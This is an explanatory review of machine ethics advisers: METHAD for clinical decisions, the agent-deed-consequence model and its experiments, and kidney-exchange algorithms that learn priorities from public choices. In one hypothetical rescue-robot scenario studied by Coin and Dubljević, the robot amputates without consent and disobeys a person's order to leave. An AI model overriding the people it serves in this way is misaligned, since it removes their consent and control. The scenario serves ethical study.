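In *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, a technical companion to the main article, Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022) conclude that the model approximates their ethicists' answers fairly well. That seems a reasonable description of a first attempt. The team does not think the model is good enough for patients. Meier and colleagues want hundreds more cases, and Meier writes that clinical use would require much higher agreement. For now, they suggest using such a system to train students or give relatives informal guidance.

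### The competent refusals

METHAD at first misjudged a type of case that most ethicists consider settled. When a fully competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, as when an adult Jehovah's Witness refuses a transfusion, its output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the label. If the label is 0, an output of 0.6 amounts to a recommendation to treat the patient by force. An output of 0.3 would still have counted as agreement, so part of the problem would not have shown up in the percentage of agreement alone.

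The cause was that the training data included too few patients who had refused treatment that would clearly have helped them. In many of the cases, the treatment was very likely to prolong life, had few side effects and left the patient with a good quality of life, and the label favoured treatment. Meier later added that patients usually want such treatments, so autonomy and medical benefit supported the same decision in the vast majority of cases.

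This is a general difficulty with learning weights from examples. If patients in the data accepted every beneficial treatment and refused every harmful one, a network that ignored patients' wishes would reach the same verdicts as one that ignored medical benefit, however many cases there were. Only cases in which the two considerations conflict can show which should take priority, and METHAD had few of those.

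The team fixed the fault by adding more altered cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor. Afterwards, METHAD recommended against treatment in their published example of a competent refusal. If the reported results come from the repaired version, they also suggest that the fix worked, because agreement was higher for refusals than for any other type of case.

The repair depended on the designers already knowing the answer. They recognised the outputs as mistakes because medical ethics and the law both allow a competent adult to refuse treatment, and they then chose examples to train the network to follow that rule. This is close to writing in the rule directly, except that they supplied it as a set of cases. If an exception were less well known, the designers might not notice that METHAD had missed it, and might even take the network's answer as a discovery about how committees weigh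 the principles.

It is also doubtful that the network has learned an overriding reason rather than a heavy one. In MedEthEx, the clause for fully autonomous refusals mentions only autonomy, so no amount of medical benefit can override such a refusal. In a weighted sum, a refusal is overriding only if its weight exceeds the largest possible total of the opposing considerations. In the toy map, benefit has a maximum of 1 and a weight of 2, so any refusal weight below −2 is enough. METHAD has many more paths from the answers to the recommendation. Training makes the refusal heavy enough for the training examples, but a patient with a greater expected benefit or a lower risk than any of those might still tip the total towards treatment.

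The results are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. METHAD matched every label for refusals in training and 92% in testing. Some of the other 8% may involve patients without full capacity, about whom reasonable ethicists would disagree. If any involve competent adults, a hospital could not accept the error rate, however high the average accuracy.

The designers could have programmed the exception as a rule, so that a refusal by a fully capable adult always produces "do not treat" and the network handles only the remaining cases. Meier and colleagues mention almost exactly this rule when they explain how logic-based systems work. It would have guaranteed the right answer in the clearest cases, but it would also have created a sharp jump between "moderately capable" and "fully capable", and they had chosen a fuzzy map partly to avoid such jumps. Their reluctance to add hard rules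 is also harder to defend because most ethicists think the right to refuse has limits but is more than just one factor among others. Beauchamp and Childress allow that preventing serious harm can sometimes justify overriding a patient's decision, but not when the patient's autonomy interests are substantial, even if the patient will die. A sum of weights can only roughly approximate that view. Meier reports that ChatGPT, which has an entirely different design, had trouble with the same kind of case.

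### Leaving out justice

METHAD covers three of the four principles. Meier and colleagues left out justice because people disagree about what is fair. Libertarians emphasise individual freedom, communitarians the welfare of the community, egalitarians equal access, and utilitarians the greatest total well-being. Health systems differ in similar ways. Britain's National Health Service offers treatment to everyone and relies heavily on quality-adjusted life years, which combine the length and quality of life that a treatment provides. The United States has traditionally left people to protect their own health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds differed widely between countries.

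Principlism avoids the dispute between moral theories until someone has to say what justice requires. Meier and colleagues did not want to build one country's view of justice into a pilot study, so METHAD considers only the individual patient and leaves questions such as whether a treatment costs too much to the user. They add that distributive justice matters little in most discussions of individual cases.

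Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, understand these reasons but call the omission "a missed opportunity". In their view, social, economic, political and historical considerations are closely tied to the other parts of an ethical judgement, and an algorithm that omits justice is unethical. They point to unequal access to critical care and vaccines during the pandemic, in the same health system where a program like METHAD would have to operate. They also want the training data to be drawn from the values of patients, families and communities.

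Leaving out justice does not make METHAD's score neutral between rich and poor patients, and this version of their argument is hard to answer. Suppose two patients have the same disease, but one grew up without decent medical care and is in worse general health. The same treatment may give that patient fewer extra years, so METHAD would receive a lower figure for beneficence and its score might favour treatment less. The user could not correct this by considering costs afterwards, because the earlier injustice has already lowered the beneficence figure.

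Their own example of a fair system, the Data Use Oversight System, is less helpful on this point. It helps committees decide who may use genetic and health data for research. It gives every applicant the same form, applies the same terms to each request and makes refusals easier to predict and appeal. These features concern procedural justice, the fairness of how people reach a decision. Meier and colleagues also discuss procedural justice at some length and call for representative cases, transparency, and ways to override or appeal a recommendation. Applying the same rules to everyone doesn't settle whether the next intensive-care bed should go to the sickest patient or to the one who would gain the most years.

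Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, also criticize the omission, which they think weakens the part of principlism that does not depend on outcomes. Benzinger and colleagues list justice among the issues neglected in the wider debate on AI in clinical ethics.

Meier and colleagues replied to their critics later in 2022, in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* The abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, separates criticism of how they developed METHAD from the question of whether anyone should use such systems. According to the reference list on PhilArchive, the reply cites Rahimzadeh and colleagues' commentary and a study by Meier of COVID-19 triage guidelines, the rules for deciding who gets scarce care. That study found that the guidelines differed considerably in how they weighted the various criteria. This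 supports the team's original reason for leaving justice out, since the designers would have had no agreed standard to take their labels from, but it does not answer the point that injustice can enter through the other inputs.

Because of this omission, METHAD cannot take into account the next patient waiting for the bed of the man on dialysis. An output of 0.7 would mean that treatment seems good for him and consistent with his known wishes, but a tired physician might easily read it as a verdict on what the hospital should do. Meier and colleagues designed the map so that others can add nodes and links to suit local laws and cultures. A hospital could add a node for its own policy on scarce beds, but it would have to state that policy openly and find cases in which ethicists had applied it.

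## The agent-deed-consequence model and its dispute with METHAD

Adding a node for scarce beds to METHAD would address only part of Coin and Dubljević's criticism, because they think the whole design gives too much weight to outcomes. They favour the agent-deed-consequence (ADC) model, a theory of moral judgement that Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine published in 2014. According to the model, people evaluate the character and intentions of whoever acts (the agent), what that person does (the deed) and what happens as a result (the consequences). They do this quickly and mostly unconsciously, then combine the three evaluations into one judgement, which conscious thought may later correct.

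The agent, deed and consequence components match the concerns of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, which would explain why each theory appeals to people and why none satisfies them in every case. For instance, most people say lying is wrong but may reluctantly accept a lie to a serial killer who asks where his intended victims are. On the ADC model, the lie is still a bad deed, but the consequences outweigh it.

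Coin and Dubljević propose a five-point scale for implementing the model on a computer. An agent scores −2 if the evaluation is strongly negative, −1 if it is weakly negative, +1 if it is weakly positive, +2 if it is strongly positive, and 0 if information about the agent is missing. Deeds and consequences are scored in the same way.

The model predicts a positive judgement when all three components are positive and a negative judgement when all three are negative. If each component is simply good or bad, these predictions cover two of the eight possible combinations. For the other six, the model suggests tendencies, such as excusing a bad outcome when a good person did the right thing, but it has no fixed rule for resolving conflicts between components. Experiments are needed to determine how much each component counts and whether one changes the effect of another.

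### Experiments with the public

*Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) tested the model with two short stories. In one, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. The researchers varied whether he had been loyal to his wife or cheating on her, whether he told her the truth or lied, and whether he turned out to be healthy or he and his wife both fell ill. In the other story, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the jewels. The instructor either calms the thief or cripples him with a blow to the neck, and the passengers and pilot either live or die. After each story, people rated how morally acceptable the main character's action was on a scale from 1 to 10.

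In the first experiment, 525 people recruited online each rated all eight versions of the syphilis story. This might have encouraged them to compare the versions, so in the second experiment 786 people each read only one version of each story. The table shows how many points the good version of each component added to the average rating, compared with the bad version.

| Story | Agent | Deed | Consequences |
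|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis, first experiment | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Syphilis, second experiment | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Hijacking, second experiment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

All nine effects were statistically significant. In the second experiment, the three components together explained about 47% of the variation in ratings of the syphilis story and 34% for the hijacking story. Age, sex, education and social status made no significant difference, though all the participants came from one Western society.

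These results support the claim that people pay attention to all three components. They give less support for building a conflict rule from those components, because the weights changed so much between the stories. According to the published regression coefficients, a loyal husband who lied and turned out to be healthy got an average rating of 4.3, below the midpoint of the scale, while a well-meaning instructor who crippled the thief and saved everyone got 8.3. Both cases combine a good agent, a bad deed and a good outcome, for which the model's sample formula gives a positive judgement.

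Even the order of the combinations changed between the stories. In the syphilis story, a good man who did the right thing with a bad outcome scored higher (8.1) than a good man who did the wrong thing with a good outcome (4.3). In the hijacking story, the first combination scored lower than the second (6.5 against 8.3). No single set of weights for "good" and "bad" can produce both orders. The five-point scale would help a little, because a designer could score the deaths as −2 and the illness as −1. That would double the outcome's influence in the hijacking story, but the outcome's effect relative to the deed was about seven times as large there as in the syphilis story.

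The components also affected one another. Honesty raised the rating of the syphilis story more when the husband had been loyal than when he had cheated. In early interviews, several people who read that a loyal husband had lied began to doubt his loyalty and suggested that perhaps he had never had the chance to cheat. They used the deed as evidence about the agent, so a program that scored the two separately could miss part of how people judge. In the hijacking story, calming the thief raised the rating less when everyone survived, so the deed and the outcome partly substituted for each other.

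Dubljević and colleagues wrote seven stories and dropped five. Experts found one implausible, readers kept asking for clarification of two, and a check showed that readers did not see the good and bad versions of the other two as intended. Dropping these stories made for a cleaner test of the theory, but it also means that the results come from unusually clear cases, while an ethics committee must also consider patients whose situations are hard to classify.

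### Philosophers in traffic

*Morality on the road* (2025) reports a similar test with 274 professional philosophers, mostly in North America. Each read one version of two everyday driving stories. In the first, a caring or abusive parent who is late for the school run stops at a yellow light or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the second, a man drives his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital.

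Across both stories, the deed accounted for 9.8% of the variation in ratings, the agent for 5.1% and the consequences for 3.8%. But the model fitted the cat story poorly, and its effects were not significant in that story, so the researchers also analysed the school-run story alone. There the agent accounted for 15%, the deed for 12% and the consequences for 4%. They think the cat story may not have conveyed the intended differences. That is plausible, but they had written two stories to show that the model works across situations, and it worked well in only one.

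In the school-run story, stopping at the light added 3.2 points to the caring parent's rating and 1.8 to the abusive parent's. As in the syphilis story, people gave a good agent more credit for a good deed. A good outcome also raised the caring parent's rating more.

The researchers had expected the philosophers' moral theories to affect how the philosophers weighted the components, but found no such effect. They suggest that people may share a universal core of moral evaluation in traffic. Their evidence is weak, because the groups they compared hardly represent three rival theories. They used a questionnaire to sort 159 of the philosophers into a virtue ethics group, 78 into a utilitarian group and 37 into a deontological group. But the virtue ethics group rated duties and rules as more important than the deontologists did, and outcomes as more important than the utilitarians did. Many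 of its members may simply have thought everything on the questionnaire mattered.

The participants in all these experiments also knew how the story ended, whereas a clinician has to decide before knowing the outcome. *Morality on the road* warns of moral luck, the tendency to judge an unlucky driver more harshly than a lucky one who took the same risk. Moral luck may also have affected the syphilis ratings, which fell when the test came back positive even though the husband did not know the result when he spoke to his wife. An adviser would have to use expected consequences, which might change the weights.

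### Scoring the rescue robot

Coin and Dubljević apply the model to a robot searching a partly collapsed building, in an example based on a collapse in Surfside, Florida. The robot finds a conscious person in severe pain with a trapped leg, and an unconscious person with a bleeding head wound. Two more people lie deeper in the rubble, where the robot cannot detect them, and the rest of the building could fall at any moment.

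In the first of three scenarios, the robot amputates the conscious person's legs without consent because time is short. It gives first aid and immediately takes both people out. They recover, but it later emerges that the robot could have saved two more people if it had kept searching. In the second scenario, the person consents to the amputation and then orders the robot to leave, with the same outcome. In the third, the robot has consent for the amputation but disobeys the order to leave, and all four people survive.

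Coin and Dubljević want different groups of people to judge such scenarios and do not assign scores themselves. The first is surprisingly hard to score:

| Component | One defensible score | Another defensible score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | +1: it is trying to save the people it has found | 0: a robot has no character to evaluate |
| Deed | −2: it amputates a conscious person's legs without asking | −1: waiting for consent could have cost both lives |
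| Consequences | +2: two people recover who might have died | −1: two others die whom it could have saved |

Coin and Dubljević do not propose adding the scores, but a program that did so could produce a total anywhere from −3 to +2. The largest disagreement is over the consequences. Someone who considers only the information available to the robot would leave out the two undiscovered victims, while someone who judges by the full outcome would include them.

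The meaning of "agent" is also uncertain. In the experiments, the agent is the person whose action people are judging. But Coin and Dubljević's example of a question about agents is whether a particular person is more worthy of saving, which concerns the victims. The difference matters in medicine because asking whether a doctor means well is harmless enough, but a program that scored patients' characters could give a dishonest patient less care.

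### The charges against METHAD

Coin and Dubljević object that METHAD's users have to enter subjective numbers, so two users could get different advice about the same patient. They are right, and METHAD's published test could not show how large the problem is, because the developers entered the values for the cases themselves. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inputs are open to interpretation and that the people who supply them can introduce bias. But some answers ought to be subjective. How much risk a patient would accept for a longer life depends on that patient's values, and the developers designed the form so that patients could help fill it in. The objection is more serious for things that staff have to estimate, such as how well a daughter knows her father's wishes. Several clinicians could complete the form for the same patient to show how much the scores vary, but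 neither team reports such a test.

The charge that METHAD lacks a neutral midpoint is weaker, because its cut-off of 0.5 favours treatment only when the output is exactly 0.5. METHAD has no range of outputs that means "too close to call", but a hospital could add one, perhaps from 0.4 to 0.6, without changing the network.

Coin and Dubljević's own model uses 0 differently, to mark missing information. This may not work very well, because an agent whose good and bad qualities balance would presumably also score 0. A program therefore could not distinguish a relative with mixed motives from one whose motives nobody knows, and in the second case it should request more information.

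Coin and Dubljević also argue that METHAD in effect counts outcomes twice, because it evaluates positive and negative outcomes separately. The form has separate questions about gains and losses, but these are usually different effects. An operation might give a patient five more years if it succeeds and also carry a small risk of killing him, and an adviser needs to know both. Double counting would occur if a user subtracted the risk from the expected gain and then entered it again as a harm. That error would count against treatment, whereas they suspect that the duplication biases METHAD towards treatment. The number of questions about outcomes also doesn't determine how much weight outcomes get, because METHAD learns the weights from its training cases.

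Their last criticism is that METHAD gives too little weight to duty and character. They mention that it omits fairness, but it does include another duty, respect for autonomy. The best evidence for their criticism is METHAD's early tendency to favour treating competent patients who had refused treatment. But a gap in the training cases caused this, not the cut-off or the separate questions about harm.

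METHAD has no input for character. This is reasonable for many of its cases, since an operation can be right for a patient even if the surgeon is mainly interested in the fee. But motives can matter when a relative speaks for someone else. Suppose a son knows his mother's wishes well but would lose her pension if she died. METHAD's form records how well informed he is, but an adviser based on the ADC model would also have a reason to consider why he wants the treatment to continue.

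Meier and colleagues' October 2022 reply cites Coin and Dubljević's article, according to the reference list on PhilArchive. All four charges concern how the team developed METHAD, not whether anyone should use such a system, and better data or a revised form could address most of them. Coin and Dubljević do not oppose such systems in principle, and in some respects they want to go further than METHAD's developers.

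### Using the ADC model for advice

Coin and Dubljević say the projects differ mainly in purpose. The work on METHAD explores how a machine can assist with moral decisions, while their own explores whether a machine can make them. They say METHAD would be unsuited to the immediate decisions of a rescue robot, but Meier and colleagues do not intend it to work without supervision in the foreseeable future. Coin and Dubljević still expect people to try to put such programs into care robots and robot surgeons. A small bias towards treatment would matter more there, because no clinician would be present to notice it.

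Coin and Dubljević would first let machines decide only in morally unambiguous situations, where agent, deed and consequence are all positive or all negative. This is a sensible precaution for a robot, but a machine restricted in this way would make a poor adviser, because people seldom need advice when a well-meaning person does the right thing and everyone benefits. The restriction would exclude their own example of a collapsed building, and probably most of the cases that reach an ethics committee.

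Their complaint about subjective inputs also applies to their own model, as the rescue robot example shows. They plan to test scenarios with several groups of people, in more than one language and in virtual reality, rather than let a single user set the parameters. They want agreement across cultures on the component scores before anyone builds the model into software. One technique they mention for building it is the fuzzy cognitive map, which METHAD already uses. Agreement on prepared scenarios would help, but someone at the bedside would still have to decide how to score a new patient's case.

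The ADC model also describes how people judge, which does not establish how they ought to judge. Dubljević and colleagues go further when they call the use of all three components "a hallmark of sound moral judgment". Their experiments cannot support this claim, because they measured only what people find acceptable. People gave a loyal husband more credit for honesty than they gave an unfaithful one. If clinicians similarly gave likeable patients more credit than unpleasant ones, a hospital would want an adviser to correct the pattern rather than reproduce it.

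Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, accepts that the model is only descriptive but proposes using it in clinical decision support, software that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment. Designers would write many scenarios that vary the agent, deed and consequences. Experts would score the components independently, give reasons for their scores and meet to discuss them. Developers would then train a system on these evaluations, and experts would review its recommendations and refine it.

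Having experts discuss their scores improves on averaging survey answers, because someone who scores an amputation as −2 has to explain why to a colleague who scores it as −1. But the proposal is still a sketch. Lozano illustrates the scenarios with a benevolent person who lies and a delinquent who tells the truth, not with patients, and reports no working system or trial.

To justify the system's recommendations, Lozano adds discourse ethics, a theory associated with the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas. It holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a discussion where all can take part, question any claim and speak without coercion. This supplies the moral premise that the ADC model lacks. A norm for withdrawing dialysis would be justified because patients, families and staff could all accept it after discussion, not because it matched most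 people's intuitions.

However, the theory fits badly with Lozano's procedure, in which experts score the scenarios, discuss them and review the results. Lozano argues elsewhere in the article that experts should hear the people affected before deciding, and that those people should help plan and develop such systems. The three steps give patients and families no role. They could join the scoring and discussions, but the 78-year-old man on dialysis cannot speak, so someone would have to argue on his behalf. The participants would again depend on how well his daughter knows what he would have wanted.

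## Kidney allocation: priorities learned from people's choices

Users apply METHAD to one patient at a time and handle questions of scarcity themselves. Transplant teams have to consider scarcity because far more people need a kidney than can get one. About 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for one when Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg wrote their article. They belong to a loose group of researchers, many of them at Duke University, who try to learn from the public which patients should have priority. In pairwise comparisons, participants choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, rather than scoring character, deeds or outcomes. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature of the patients counted in those choices.

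### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Most people have two kidneys and need only one, so a patient's relative may offer to donate. Often the two are medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, incompatible pairs swap donors. If a woman's husband can donate to a stranger, and the stranger's sister can donate to the woman, both patients get a kidney. The operations in a swap have to take place at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own relative had a kidney, so exchanges usually limit a swap to two to four pairs. Finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is too complex for a person, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms.

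Sometimes the algorithm finds several equally large solutions. If the woman's pair could swap with either of two other pairs, but not both, either swap would give two people kidneys and leave one patient without. A standard algorithm picks between the solutions arbitrarily. In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020; first version 2018) propose using the public's moral judgements to break such ties.

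The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, which patient attributes an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to take into account. The four attributes most often named as ones that ought to count were age (80 mentions), health related to behaviour, such as diet and drug use (53), other aspects of health (44), and whether the patient had dependents (18). The question had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total. The researchers also suspect that more people would have accepted a criminal record as relevant if asked about it directly.

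They kept the top three attributes and gave each one two possible values, which makes eight patient profiles. Another 289 people then each judged all 28 possible pairs of profiles, for a total of 8,092 choices.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | How often respondents chose this profile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
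| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every profile *i* has a positive score *p*ᵢ, and the probability that a respondent prefers profile *i* to profile *j* is

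P(*i* preferred to *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

If two profiles have scores of 1 and 0.25, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one in 1/1.25 = 80% of comparisons. Only the ratio matters, so scores of 4 and 1 would give the same prediction.

A program estimates the scores by searching for the values that make the observed choices most probable. The fit is usually approximate. In an example from the paper, 100 people compare three patients. They choose *a* over *b* 63 times, *a* over *c* 72 times and *b* over *c* 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64%, 71% and 59% for the same three choices.

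A high score means that people choose a profile reliably. The top profile scores about four times as high as the next, so the model predicts that 81% of respondents would choose it over the second. Freedman and colleagues caution that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. Their respondents also never had to choose between one patient and two.

For both reasons, they use the scores only to break ties. The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. If saving more patients conflicts with the public's priorities, saving more patients comes first, so two patients with the lowest score always take precedence over one with the highest.

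The researchers tested the method in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. The algorithm matched about 62% of pairs with or without priorities. All eight patient profiles had roughly the same chance of a match when the algorithm ignored priorities, but when it applied them, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one.

Almost all of this effect fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types, where the patient has type O or the donor has type AB. Type O patients can receive a kidney only from a type O donor, and type AB donors can give only to a type AB patient. The new policy would barely change the chances of a 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type, but it could determine whether one with type O gets a kidney.

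The researchers then replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) in the same order, and the results barely changed. The effect came from the ranking of the profiles, not the size of the gaps between their scores. This simplifies the designers' work, but it means a slim majority for one profile can affect patients almost as much as near-unanimity.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using these scores in a real exchange, because their respondents may not represent the public and the study used only two patient ages, which is too few. They also think people judging a patient with skin cancer in remission should hear the prognosis from an expert. They would involve patients, donors and surgeons too, although they doubt that medical training helps much in deciding whether a patient's small children should count.

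### Disagreement behind a single score

Suppose that in a survey, 60 of 100 people always favour a patient with young children and 40 always favour one who has waited longer. The Bradley-Terry scores would be 1 and 0.67, which predict a 60% preference for the parent. The scores would be the same if all 100 people found the choice difficult and each chose the parent 60% of the time, so they would not show whether people firmly disagreed or were all unsure. In either case, the algorithm would favour the parent every time it had to break a tie between these two patients.

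With three groups of equal size, the scores can be even less informative. Suppose one group ranks three patients A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. By symmetry, the model has to give all three patients the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair instead of the actual two-to-one split.

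Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, reanalysed the same survey with a model economists use to estimate how consumers' tastes vary. The model estimates how the weights people give to age, drinking and cancer are distributed across the population. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program randomly draws one set of weights from that distribution and uses it to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The draw does not depend on the donor's own views. The program therefore breaks most ties according to common views and a few according to unusual ones. As before, the scores never reduce the number of transplants.

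To compare the methods, Freedman recorded the position of each recipient's profile in the ranking the program had drawn, from 1 (most preferred) to 8. Over 50 simulations, the median of the average ranks was 3.24 with varying weights, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. Freedman takes this as evidence that varying weights satisfy people's preferences better. The evidence is weak, because the varying-weights algorithm selects recipients using the same drawn rankings as the measure, so its better result was to be expected. A fairer test would be to show the resulting allocations to new respondents and ask which they preferred.

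A better argument for the proposal may be that patients with unpopular profiles did better under varying weights than under a single set of scores, though still worse than with no priorities. A 70-year-old who used to drink heavily would no longer lose every tie against a healthier 30-year-old. However, two patients in the same position can get different priority because of a random draw. Whether that is fair depends on why people disagree, which the survey data cannot show. It seems right that a reasonable minority view should sometimes prevail, but there is no reason to let simple prejudice influence who gets a kidney.

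### Modelling one person at a time

An algorithm that advises a single surgeon can avoid combining opinions by learning only from that surgeon. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues compared models of individuals with models of the whole group, using two surveys of 30 and 80 people. Each person answered up to 600 questions about kidney allocation. The researchers tried three machine-learning methods on each survey. The individual models were more accurate in five of the six comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. In the sixth, the group model was more accurate by one percentage point.

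The conclusion that individual models "consistently outperformed" group models is therefore too strong. But each individual model had only one person's answers to learn from, so even a small advantage suggests that people differ in ways worth modelling. That advantage may also understate how much they differ. The inputs included details such as the respondent's city, which could have helped the group model distinguish between respondents. And the surveys paired most patients at random, which probably produced many easy questions on which nearly everyone agreed.

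A model of one person can still misrepresent how that person thinks. The usual approach gives every feature a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a second child adds as much to a patient's priority as the first. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation and found that half of them did not reason this way. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Four thought waiting time mattered only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

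The interviewees also gave different reasons for counting the same feature. Some counted past drinking against a patient because drinking might damage the new kidney, others because they thought the patient had behaved irresponsibly. A program trained only on their choices could give drinking the same weight for both groups. It would then predict the same judgement from both groups about a patient who had since stopped drinking for good, although only the second group would still have a reason to count the drinking against that patient.

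Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, developed a model that can represent thresholds. It learns how a person converts each feature into points and adds the points up. The points for one feature can depend on another. In the model learned for one participant, having one dependent rather than none mattered far more than having two rather than one, and extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents.

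The model predicted 78% of this participant's choices, and an ordinary weighted sum predicted 76%. Across all participants, the two were about equally accurate, with both at 90% in one survey and at 90% and 89% in the other, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. The choice between them matters more when the advice has to be explained, because a surgeon who cares only whether a patient has children would not recognise "two children count twice as much as one" as their own reason.

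Cousins and colleagues could check whether their model had found the correct rules only for simulated decision-makers, whose rules they had written themselves. A real person's rules are not known in advance. The interviews suggest showing people the rule that the model found and asking whether they accept it, though people do not always know what influenced their choices.

### The same question on different days

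All these models assume that a person has fairly settled priorities. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same questions repeatedly over two weeks. The data seem to come from the surveys that Sheraz and colleagues used. Each participant could complete up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and the order of their features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice.

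The simpler of the two studies described patients by the decades of life they would gain, their child dependents, their past drinking and their serious crimes. The other described them by years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weight and the hours they could work after the transplant. The researchers recruited 30 and 82 people respectively, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who had answered at least 300 questions. People who stay for enough sessions to answer that many questions may be more conscientious than most, and perhaps more consistent.

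In one of the difficult comparisons, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, was obese and would be able to work twice as many hours as A. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more frequent choice. It averaged 99% or more for the easy comparisons in both studies. For the three difficult comparisons in the larger study, it averaged between 86% and 88%, so people departed from their usual answer about one time in eight. These figures overstate people's consistency because stability cannot fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 repetitions would score about 59% on average. Individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of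 the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six comparisons.

Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers, since in the difficult comparisons they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the patients just described, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, and the others took 9.1. The number of differences between the patients did not explain much either. In one easy comparison, the patients differed on all five features, and people still gave the same answer 99% of the time.

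The best predictor of whether participants changed their answers was how close the two patients were by the participant's own standards. The researchers estimated each participant's weights and used them to calculate a priority score for each patient. In the difficult comparisons, participants changed their answers more often when the gap between the scores was smaller (a correlation of 0.54). This does not prove that closeness causes the changes, but it is what one would expect if people waver when two patients seem almost equal to them.

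Some of the wavering may be harmless. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Wednesday without changing their mind. The survey had no option for saying that the claims were equal. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a version of the website that lets people flip a coin instead, which would help separate indifference from inconsistency. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, though, four of the 20 people changed an opinion they had expressed earlier, and six said they were unsure of their judgements.

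The changes make it harder to build an adviser, because a person's answers are least reliable on close calls, which provide the most information about that person's weights. Easy comparisons provide little, since almost any sensible weights give the same answer. The surgeon is also most likely to want advice on close calls.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for millions of possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average and models of two different people agreed on 73%, so people seem to agree with themselves across sessions only slightly more than they agree with others.

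That comparison probably understates how consistent each person is. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, whereas the models of the same person used one session each and so had far less data. As a control, the researchers generated answers from a fixed set of rules, and models of different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions could therefore come from the small samples rather than from any change in the person.

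The remedy for a simple survey is to repeat the difficult questions on several days. An adviser could also report that a case is too close to call when the person has given conflicting answers to similar cases.

### Correcting people's answers

Repeating a question will not help if someone gives the same mistaken answer every time. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope to remove such mistakes by correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias. They take the idea partly from US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

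They propose to measure each kind of error by experiment. To detect ignorance, researchers would give respondents different amounts of information and see whether their choices changed. To detect confusion, they would describe the patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gave a feature great weight only when there were many features to consider, that weight might come from confusion.

Researchers would address bias in two steps. First, they would leave out features such as race and religion, which nearly all of their respondents agreed should not count. Other features can stand in for these, as a postal code can for race, so the second step would be to compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients got the kidney, and adjust the model if the rates differed. This comparison would require data on race, even though the model that makes the predictions would not use it.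 Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they have not tested all of these steps.

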